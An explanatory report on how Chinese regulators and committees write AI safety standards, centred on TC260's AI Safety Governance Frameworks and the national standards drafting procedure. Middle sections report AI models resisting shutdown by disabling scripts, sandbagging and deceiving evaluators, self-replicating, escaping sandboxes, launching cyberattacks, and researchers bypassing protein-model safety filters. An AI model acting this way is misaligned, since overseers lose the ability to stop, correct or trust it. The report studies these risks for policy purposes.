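# How Chinese Regulators and Firms Write AI Safety Standards, and What the Standards Ask of Frontier Models

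## The regulators, the standards bodies and the kinds of rule they make

China has no general AI law. It regulates AI mainly through rules that government departments issue and through technical standards. A technical standard specifies what a product, service or process should achieve, and often how to test it. Committees of officials, state institutes, universities and companies write the Chinese AI standards. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all take part, so they help write the standards that regulators use to judge them.

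Much of this work goes under the heading of *anquan* (安全), a word that means both "safety" and "security". In a note to their translation of *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain that the word covers protection from both accidental and deliberate harm, and that they chose the English word case by case. Their translation calls the same family of standards "Safety and governance" in one diagram and "Security and governance" in the next. An English title is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese standard covers. An "AI security" standard may deal with hackers, a model's own faults or prohibited speech, and readers can tell which only from its clauses.

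### Five terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A speaker in December 2025 gave DeepSeek as the Chinese example, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. To look for it, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether AI agents (models that act through software tools) would copy themselves unprompted when their load suddenly surged or their operating resources were cut. More than half of 21 models showed a tendency to do so, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI.

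Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause mass harm, and even a model that follows instructions perfectly can have them. Concordia AI's newsletter also covers a test of models that generate protein sequences and structures. Researchers from Peking University and elsewhere bypassed the models' safety filters in up to 70% of attempts, often getting them to regenerate harmful proteins.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to other machines and keep running after its operators shut down the original. The Shanghai experiment measured a possible step towards loss of control.

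Content control rules limit what a model may say, mainly on politically prohibited or illegal material. In September 2025, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies that lists "content security" as one of three classes of incident. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest severity. The same class includes a model sharing hacking techniques, so content control and dangerous capabilities partly overlap. But a rule about what a model tells users may miss an agent that carries out an attack without explaining it.

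### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is the lead regulator of public AI services. It is both a Party and a state body, and signs some documents as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC writes the binding measures for online services, runs the procedure for filing algorithms and AI services, and proposes standards to accompany its measures. It can investigate and punish firms, but does so only occasionally, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The cybersecurity division of the Public Security Bureau, known as the "cyber police", does more of the inspecting and can detain suspects.

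The Ministry of Public Security oversees the cyber police and runs its own cybersecurity regimes. It grades networks by how much protection they need and has the main authority over critical information infrastructure, where it gained power alongside the CAC, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities*. The ministry also helps write internet rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, has assigned it, the CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) to jointly revise the basic regulation on internet information services.

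MIIT promotes the AI industry and supervises data security in industry and telecommunications. In August 2026 Xin Guobin, an MIIT vice minister, said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). Such totals are hard to compare because officials count standards of different kinds and at different stages of drafting.

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is China's general market regulator and oversees the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). SAC issues the national standards, whichever ministry wanted them. SAMR also represents China's standards work abroad. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that SAMR credits China with leading 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors. The number is much smaller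 in the main international committee on AI, where, according to SESEC, Chinese experts had led six published standards by December 2025 and were leading five more.

The armed forces are visibly involved in standards work, though less so in AI safety than in information technology generally. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists 114 members of the committee, known as TC28, and 13 of them come from the Central Military Commission, the armed forces or their institutes. One of the 13 is a vice chairman, and another vice chairman comes from the civilian agency for defence industry. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has no seat under its own name. National security experts also join the public debate. In 2025, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations,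 a leading national security think tank, warned that people could lose control of advanced, self-learning AI.

### Three committees and their overlaps

TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, writes most Chinese AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance. The spring meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as TC260's chairman. The two bodies have been linked for about a decade. When Lu Wei headed the CAC, one of its vice ministers presided over the first meeting of a renewed TC260, which also opened to foreign companies, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* by the American industry group USITO. By April 2026, TC260 had published more than 400 national standards, from cryptography to AI, and was preparing over 80 more, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). It set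 up WG9, a working group for AI safety, in March 2026.

The second committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, is the AI subcommittee of TC28 and the Chinese counterpart of the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It covers basic concepts, technology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance and products. By December 2025, SC42 and a coordinating group had identified 344 standards for the national AI system, of which 136 were national and 208 were industry standards. Safety is a modest part of the 2024 guidelines for this work, which MIIT, the CAC, SAC and the state planning agency issued together. "Safety and governance" is one of seven families of standards in the guidelines, and the others cover areas such as chips, data, products and factories.

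MIIT set up the third committee, MIIT/TC1, in December 2024. Its remit includes testing, datasets, large models and AI risk, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). It writes industry standards, which the ministry can approve itself. SESEC reports that in its first year TC1 attracted more than 800 member organisations and took 88 standards through working-group review.

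SESEC sees possible competition between TC1 and SC42. Both deal with large models and with "embodied" AI, meaning robots, and MIIT backs both. One of the ministry's vice ministers, Xiong Jijun, chairs SC42's parent committee. The main difference is that TC1 writes industry standards and SC42 writes national ones. Under China's Standardization Law, a ministry may make an industry standard only where no recommended national standard exists, so if SC42 gets a national standard through first, it can prevent TC1 from issuing an industry standard on the same topic. TC1 may be quicker, however, because it needs only MIIT's approval.

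SC42 and TC260 overlap on generative AI. Alibaba Cloud has proposed a national standard on managing generative AI risks to SC42's trustworthy AI group, while TC260 writes the security requirements for generative AI services. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT, runs the secretariats of both committees, so they may be aware of any duplication. TC260 matters more to a company with a public chatbot, because the company has to satisfy the CAC.

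### The ladder of instruments

The Standardization Law, revised in 2017, determines how binding a standard is. AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* gives the text in English. Statutes and departmental rules rank above all standards. The law's list of standards omits guiding technical documents and TC260's own papers, though both are in common use. The table lists the instruments from most to least binding.

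| Instrument | Who issues it | What follows if a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The penalties in the law, from fines to criminal liability |
| CAC measures | The CAC, often jointly with other departments | Warnings, orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties under the laws behind the measures |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises; the responsible ministry organises the drafting | The firm may not offer the product or service; civil liability, an entry in its credit record, and criminal liability in serious cases |
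| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | Nothing by itself; civil liability if the firm has publicly declared that it follows the standard |
| Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | SAC | Nothing by itself; the document may later become a GB/T or a GB |
| Industry standard | A ministry, such as MIIT, which files it with SAC | As for a GB/T |
| Association standard | Industry associations, alliances and learned societies | As for a GB/T, plus whatever the members have agreed among themselves |
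| TC260 technical document or practice guide | TC260 | No penalty of its own, though a regulator may test against it |

Mandatory standards cover matters such as health, safety of life and property, and national security, and no other standard may set weaker requirements. For most of the AI boom, regulators relied on documents that rank below these. But the CAC has now proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, and TC260 is preparing another for companion chatbots.

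The guiding technical document suits subjects that change too fast for a settled standard. In June 2026 SAMR announced that it would use such documents first for "world models", AI systems that simulate an environment, to build agreement quickly and set the limits of compliance early (每日经济新闻, *我国加快智能体等前沿技术领域标准制定速度*, 2026). At the end of 2025 SC42 was working on nine such documents for agents. Experts on those projects told the committee that the documents might become recommended or even mandatory standards after a trial period.

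TC260's technical documents serve a similar purpose but are less formal. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes them as groundwork for national standards, or as interim "quasi-standards" where no national standard exists. TC260 issued one on generative AI services in March 2024, and by May it had released a draft recommended national standard for comment, based largely on the same text.

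### How a recommended standard comes to bind

Firms can legally decline to follow a GB/T, but they have less freedom to do so when a regulator uses it to check compliance with a binding rule. The rule sets a general duty, such as keeping a generative AI service secure, without defining what counts as secure enough. A committee guided by the regulator then writes a standard with measurable requirements, and the regulator, or a tester working for it, assesses services against it. A firm that fails has not breached the Standardization Law, but it may not get the approval it needs under the binding rule.

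TC260 openly described this use in its 2024 draft on generative AI, writing that the draft could guide firms' security assessments and also "serve as a reference for relevant authorities". It presented the draft as a supporting document for the broad interim measures on generative AI that the CAC and six other departments had issued in 2023. SC42's GB/T 45288, a set of three recommended standards on large models from December 2025, is a similar case. According to CESI, they provide a uniform national benchmark for checking that a model's performance, safety and services comply with the law.

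The same thing can happen with the lowest-ranking documents. In November 2025 the CAC proposed a cybersecurity label for internet-connected products, starting with home cameras. TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide in March 2026 as the testing basis for the label, and a working group took up a proposal for a national standard only afterwards. A camera maker that wants the label has to take the guide into account, even though it has no legal force.

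Firms can also bind themselves to standards, because they must disclose which ones they apply and their products must then meet them. A company that advertises compliance with a GB/T and falls short is liable in civil law, much as if it had missed a mandatory standard, though the harsher consequences apply only to mandatory standards.

A developer can skip a recommended standard's paragraph on loss of control with little consequence if no regulator tests for it. But if a content test decides whether a chatbot may launch, the developer has to pass it, even when the standard that contains the test is formally only recommended.

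### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, the country's core statute in that field, in October 2025, and the change took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, by Geopolitechs, lawmakers, local governments and members of the public had asked for the revised law to respond to AI's rapid spread. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, training data and computing power, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity. It will also improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and the supervision of *anquan*.

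Concordia AI reads the article as creating no new obligation for developers. That seems right, because the article contains no threshold, no test and no penalty for an unsafe model. It is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which sets out what the state will do. Regulators can cite its wording when they write more detailed rules.

Other parts of the amendment have more force because they raise fines. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for ordinary network operators that neglect their cybersecurity duties, where the consequences are grave, rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan (about $286,000). For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. An AI company that runs an online service is a network operator, so a large data leak could expose it to the higher fine. A model that deceives its users would expose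 the company to that fine only if the deception also breached a cybersecurity duty.

### Why there is no general AI law

Earlier legislative plans had included a single AI law, but that project had stalled by the time of the amendment. Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) described a strategic shift to a more flexible framework. This framework is appealing partly because departmental measures and standards are easier to revise than a statute. The current Five-Year Plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation", which a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* explains as letting innovation proceed and stepping in quickly once concrete risks appear. That approach is reasonable for companion chatbots, whose harms show up case by case, but it suits loss of control less well because the first clear case might come too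 late to be a useful trigger. Local governments are also passing AI regulations, which 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) treats as path-finding for national rules.

Chinese officials returned to the idea of a general AI law in 2026. In May the State Council promised in the preface to its annual legislative plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI. But the plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), includes no AI law among the 14 drafts due for submission or in the longer list of drafts in preparation. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on an AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the commission, again promised to speed up "foundational" and comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days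 later the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session in which it ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those passed.

Legal scholars have published drafts, but the government has not announced a date for an official draft. Even if one comes soon, the standards are likely to keep their role. In the same statement, Wang Ruomeng promised *anquan* standards for the whole life cycle of AI, alongside the new legislation.

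## How the agenda is set: the AI Safety Governance Frameworks

Chinese work on AI safety standards starts from a list of risks, which TC260 publishes as the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. The framework sorts AI risks into classes, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and proposes broader measures for government and industry. Firms have no duty to follow it, but its entries gain force if a committee turns them into standards and a regulator tests firms against those standards.

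Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) say the framework's closest American equivalent is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. But they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster.

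The framework also lets the CAC steer the field without passing new rules. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law after its measures on generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. That description fits 2025 better than 2026, when the CAC proposed a mandatory standard for agents.

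Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. Each version does come with an official English translation, and the first was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that China made in October 2023. But TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Version 3.0 also came out at Cybersecurity Week, in Jinan on 14 September 2026. If the audience is mostly Chinese ministries, committees and developers, the framework's entries are better evidence of which standards will follow.

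### What each version added

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework sorted risks by kind but not by severity, unlike the EU's AI Act, which sets different duties for each of four risk levels. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), grading appeared only as an idea for future regulation, tied to thresholds of computing and reasoning capacity that nobody had yet set.

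The framework has covered loss of control since version 1.0, in which the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how this wording changed. Version 2.0 added a trigger, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including an AI "breaking loose".

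Version 2.0, from September 2025, was much fuller, listing nearly thirty risks. Wen says it added "derivative" risks, such as harm to employment, and a set of basic principles for trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, it was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The drafters worried that a flaw in an open model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. Chinese developers release many of the leading open-weight models, so these risks concern the country's own industry.

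In version 3.0 the emphasis moved to agents. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The body of the document lists four groups of agent risks:

- misuse of identities and permissions, for instance when an agent has more access than its task requires
- errors in reasoning and planning, including an attacker's hijacking of the agent's goal
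- poisoned or hijacked tools
- false, corrupted or stolen memories

An appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, more than the chapter on technical countermeasures for all risks. Earlier in the year, TC260 had published a 90-page report on agents, with 11 threats and measures against each. That report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It also included limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene, which Concordia AI took as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

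### The three classes of risk

Version 3.0 divides risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are defects in the model, its algorithms, its data or the computing infrastructure under it. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly or maliciously, or when it fails in use. This class contains the entries on agents, robots and cyberattack. Secondary risks (the same Chinese term as Wen's "derivative") are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include AI escaping human control.

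Misaligned behaviour can fall into any of the three classes of risk. A model that deceives its testers has an inherent defect, an agent that drifts from its user's intention is an application risk, and an AI that nobody can stop is a secondary risk. The technical countermeasures are grouped into the same three classes, so a committee that worked on only one class could easily miss part of the misalignment problem.

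Content control also appears in the classes, even where the subject sounds purely technical. The entry on attacks that insert malicious instructions into a model's input lists the output of illegal information as the result. Training data with false or biased content counts as a risk partly because it disturbs the "alignment" of the model's values, and the worst result is again illegal output. Elsewhere in the same chapter, "safety alignment" refers to training a model to internalise safety rules. A Chinese standard on alignment could therefore cover content control, training in safety rules, or both.

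The inherent risks also include a foreign policy entry, which accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Sheehan and Singer, writing about version 2.0, ask how the Party ranks so many different concerns. They conclude that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so, and that the newer entries were an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks.

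### Grades of risk

Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk and three criteria for assigning them: the system's level of intelligence, what it is used for and the scale of its use. Version 3.0 keeps the three criteria, and TC260 wants the countermeasures to match the grade. Sheehan and Singer found the 2.0 scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after Version 2.0 was published, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

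These criteria suit products already on the market. A diagnostic system in a hospital would rank high for its application, and a chatbot with a hundred million users would rank high for its scale. A frontier model still in testing has few users and no settled application, so only its level of intelligence could raise its grade. That is a weakness, because some of the incidents TC260 describes in version 3.0 happened during tests. Open-weight models are also hard to grade, because the developer cannot know at release how many people will run the model or what they will use it for.

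### Who compiled the frameworks

TC260 has published all three versions under the CAC's guidance. It shared official responsibility for Version 2.0 with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC. Version 2.0's acknowledgements named leading state technical institutes, research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Both firms therefore have a say in which risks matter and in the standards that follow.

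The official notice of version 3.0 does not mention CNCERT-CC. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, followed by unnamed institutes and companies. CNCERT-CC may be among the unnamed contributors, and Xinhua gives no reason for the change. The most prominent partner is now a research institute rather than an incident response team, and one of the CAC's own technical centres has a leading role.

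### What version 3.0 contains on misalignment

TC260 lists four inherent risks of models, and the fourth is behaviour that departs from expectations (行为偏离预期). To complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The scenario in version 1.0 involved self-awareness and a desire for power, but here a model could do all of this without either, just by trying to finish an ordinary task.

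A box next to the entry lists three kinds of incident from industry reports. In the first, models that users had told to shut down rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. In the second, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, to get a better verdict from the evaluators. In the third, models trying to raise their test scores exploited weaknesses in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside. The drafters conclude that as models become more autonomous, AI will be harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests will be harder to trust.

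The box names no companies, but there had been examples in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times mentions a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, which the model repository Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a closed test environment) at the British AI Security Institute, so Chinese drafters could not treat the problem as purely American.

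In another of the four entries, TC260 says that a model does not properly internalise safety rules if developers do too little safety alignment during training. TC260 then criticises both closed and open release. The makers of closed models set the safety rules on their own, and outsiders can hardly audit them. With open models, anyone may be able to remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

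In the preface, TC260 warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI. It writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models and algorithms learn, optimise and improve themselves. It says the possibility that this progress may outrun human foresight and control deserves attention and vigilance. Over two years, the drafters went from describing the danger as something they could not rule out, to a sudden leap, to a trend they consider visible. This is a large change for a document that has to pass through the CAC.

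### Xi's speech and the meaning of "loss of control"

Two months before version 3.0 came out, Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. He said AI should always remain under human control and that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 put nearly the same list, in the same order, into version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control.

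Xi also seems to have drawn on TC260's vocabulary in his speech. He asked for attention to "inherent and secondary" risks, which are the names of two of the technical committee's three risk classes. The committee's next document then used phrases from his speech.

Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. MIRI, an American research institute that works on the danger of AI escaping human control, reads the speech as a warning about that danger. Its memo collects statements that show China's willingness to cooperate, so MIRI had no reason to dwell on other readings.

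Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies is more cautious in DigiChina's *Forum*. "Controllability" is an old theme in Chinese AI policy, and it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But Arcesati thinks "loss of control" (失控) probably does refer to AI systems going wrong. Xi had used the term in January about future technologies in general, but the speech was the first known time he had applied it to AI specifically. Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders share the worries of alignment researchers. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, pointed to a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power in an age of AI.

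Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem and regulate applications. Now that they are close to the frontier, a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects practical results, probably more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what developers may release.

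Opinion inside China was unsettled before the speech. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that the government had opened AI safety for discussion but had not decided on a position.

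Version 3.0's principle on loss of control begins with agents whose behaviour runs out of control, and its box describes models that resist shutdown. The people who turn political phrases into technical documents evidently took this phrase to include misaligned AI. This is weaker evidence about Xi's own view, and the broader reading in the Party journal could also be correct.

### Weapons and cyberattack

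The frameworks also address how people could misuse a capable model that follows instructions. In version 2.0, the drafters warned of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which terrorists and extremists might obtain through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Sheehan and Singer regard the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that AI training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the treatment of extreme risks among the version's most important changes.

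Other parts of the government were slower to follow. According to Concordia AI, China's official white paper on arms control raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not cover AI's role in the other weapons or in cyberattacks. Version 3.0 includes a general aim to study shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks but does not set out what they would require.

TC260 is more detailed on cyberattack. Version 3.0 has three entries on it:

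- People with little skill can launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language, and could even build autonomous cyberweapons.
- Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt, and countries with weaker AI may fall behind.
- An agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself.

The third entry combines misalignment with a dangerous capability. A box on the subject cites studies and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations, broke through the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks. Cyberattacks were also a political concern that week. The day before the release, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's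 critical infrastructure.

### Whether anyone could test the countermeasures

Most of the frameworks' countermeasures for frontier risks are not specific enough to test. Two competent testers could disagree on whether a firm had carried them out, so they need more work before they could go into a standard.

| Risk | Countermeasure | Could a tester check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model resists shutdown or escapes control | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations; humans keep the final decision (version 2.0) | Partly. A tester can press the switch, but needs a time limit and a model with some reason to resist |
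| A model hides its abilities from testers | Tests that change with the technology, run by firms, third parties and regulators (compilers of version 3.0) | Not yet. Three rounds of testing do not help if the model deceives every tester |
| AI speeds up its own development | Attention and vigilance (preface to version 3.0) | No |
| Help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles | Excluding sensitive data from training (version 2.0) | Partly. An auditor can search the data once somebody has defined "sensitive" |
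| Cyberattack by an agent | Limits on behaviour, isolation in a sandbox and real-time monitoring (the controls whose weakness worries the drafters of version 3.0) | Partly. Isolation is the easiest, since an agent either gets out or does not |
| Flaws that spread from open-weight models | "Strengthened" assessment of how flaws spread (version 2.0) | No |

Another problem with the weapons countermeasure is that keeping dangerous documents out of the training data does little against a model that can find them while it answers. The drafters described this route. Testing what the model can help a user do would cover both routes without requiring access to the developer's training data.

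The shutdown switch is the closest to a usable requirement, but testing it without interrupting a task would miss the failure described in version 3.0, where a model in the middle of a task disables the script meant to stop it. A better test would give the model a task and access to the script, then order it to stop halfway through.

Two officials from the bodies that compiled version 3.0 discussed testing in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said the plan is to combine self-assessment by firms, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. This arrangement could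 work for frontier risks, but the tests would have to be written first.

In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines that go a little further than the framework on agents. They tell developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. They also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. A tester could check whether a blocking mechanism exists, but would still need a numerical threshold to check whether it has improved enough.

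### From a list of risks to a list of standards

TC260 uses a second document, the AI Safety Standards System, to turn the framework into standards projects. It released version 1.0 as a draft in January 2025, four months after the first framework. The document lists the standards China would need to put the framework into practice, including those still to be written. A risk in the framework can become the title of a planned standard on this list, and then a drafting project.

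The frameworks do shape the standards, but some risks are addressed sooner than others. By October 2025, listed standards on labelling AI-generated content were already in force. Labelling is easier to write rules for than deception by a model, because an inspector can see whether a label is there. It also serves the CAC's established interest in online content.

The Standards System lags behind the frameworks. Version 1.0 was written for the 2024 list of risks, before TC260 introduced grades or an appendix on agents. In 2026, after TC260 had created WG9, AI Safety in China still expected a revision and treated its timing as a key sign of WG9's direction. TC260 has started on new standards, including some for agents and companion chatbots, without waiting for the revision.

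## How a national AI safety standard is drafted, and what firms do at each step

TC260's new standards on agents and companion chatbots have to go through the same procedure as every other Chinese national standard. SAMR's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), in force since March 2023, set out the steps. Che, Du and Pang (2024), who work at the state-run China National Institute of Standardization, explain the steps in *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* for the people who run committees and write drafts.

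A technical committee such as TC260 takes a recommended national standard from proposal to final text. Only a government department, such as the CAC, can apply for a mandatory standard, and the committee then advises the department. Most of TC260's projects are for recommended standards. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists 84 projects, and only one, on the data links of civil drones, has a project number marked as mandatory.

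### A recommended standard, step by step

Anyone may propose a standard, including a company, a university or a private citizen. Citizens need only supply a title and explain why the standard is necessary and feasible, according to Che and colleagues, but a firm that hopes to lead the drafting will want to bring a draft. TC260's full membership then has to vote for the proposal before an application goes to SAC. One of the CAC's deputy directors chairs TC260, so a proposal that the CAC dislikes is unlikely to reach SAC.

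Some committees add their own conditions. The National Data Standardization Technical Committee's working procedure (2025) requires at least three member organisations to apply together, and it normally bars an organisation that has missed a deadline from starting a new project. These rules don't apply to TC260, but under such rules a small developer would find it easier to join a large firm's proposal than to make its own.

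SAC decides whether the proposal becomes a project. A specialised review institution looks for overlap with existing standards, and experts assess the content. SAC then posts the project online for comment, generally for at least 30 days. The notice usually names the proposed drafting organisations, so competitors can see who intends to write the text.

Once SAC approves the project, the drafters have 18 months to submit a finished text and may request one extension of up to six months. Che and colleagues advise drafters to do the technical comparisons and testing before they apply, because the schedule leaves little time afterwards. Assessors also look closely at how mature the first draft is. Much of a standard may therefore be written before the project is approved, and a firm that brings a tested draft has probably already settled the standard's structure.

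TC260's standard on grading AI risks is an example of this early start. The committee was looking for drafters in September 2025. In January 2026, it released a draft practice guide on AI application security. The guide refers readers to the national grading standard and lists five grades, the same number as in version 2.0 of the framework. In April, SESEC still listed the grading standard as being drafted.

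The drafting group does the detailed work. TC260's rules for these groups, as translated by SESEC (2019), gave the lead organisation 30 days to advertise for participants, who had to be members of TC260's working groups. The group had to meet at least every two months, and members received the text a week before each meeting. Each participant had to send technical staff for the whole project. If its delegates missed two meetings in a row, or it replaced them more than three times, TC260 treated it as having withdrawn. Lead organisations, including companies, could not publicly contradict the draft's technical content.

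Working groups discuss proposals and drafts in plenary meetings, but under the national rules the full committee holds the formal votes. For a firm without a committee seat, the working group is the main place to object before the public sees the text.

The committee then publishes the draft for comment, generally for at least 60 days. An explanatory document gives the reasons for the main requirements, any test results, a comparison with foreign standards and an account of serious disagreements. The drafters have to accept, partly accept or reject each comment, and give reasons for rejections. Under the 2019 rules, participants next tried out the draft in practice and reported to TC260's secretariat. This trial is a good opportunity for a firm to get a number changed, because the firm can put on record that a test gives inconsistent results or that no existing product can pass it.

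The committee then reviews the text at a meeting, in person or online. Drafters who sit on the committee take part and vote, as Che and colleagues point out. This applies to AI safety, which has a committee. In fields without one, an expert group of at least 15 people reviews the text, three quarters of the votes must be in favour, and drafters may not take part.

SAC makes the final decision after the review institution checks whether the drafters followed the procedure and whether the text complies with other rules, including those on fair competition. SAC then numbers and publishes the standard, which usually takes effect six months later. The 2022 measures set no deadline for SAC's decision, and most of TC260's delays may arise at this stage. Of the 84 projects on SESEC's list, 28 were being drafted in April 2026, 13 were out for public comment, 7 were under review and 36 were awaiting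 approval. A few had taken far longer than the rules now allow. A project on supply chains for critical infrastructure, numbered in 2019, was still under review, and a 2023 project on opening public data was still out for comment.

The committee or its supervising ministry or association must review a published standard within about five years. SAC can change individual requirements sooner by issuing an amendment sheet. It can also clarify ambiguous clauses without revising the text, by issuing interpretations that have the same force as the standard.

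### The mandatory route

SAMR's *Measures for the Administration of Compulsory National Standards* (2020) govern the second route. They leave more to government departments and allow more time, except in an emergency.

| Step | Recommended standard | Mandatory standard |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to SAC | The technical committee, after a vote of all its members | A government department, after consulting other departments |
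| Comment on the project | At least 30 days | At least 30 days, or 7 if urgent |
| Writing the text | 18 months, plus up to 6 | 24 months, plus up to 12 |
| Comment on the draft | At least 60 days | At least 60 days, or 30 if urgent |
| Approval | SAC, with no set deadline | SAC, on the State Council's authority, normally within two months |
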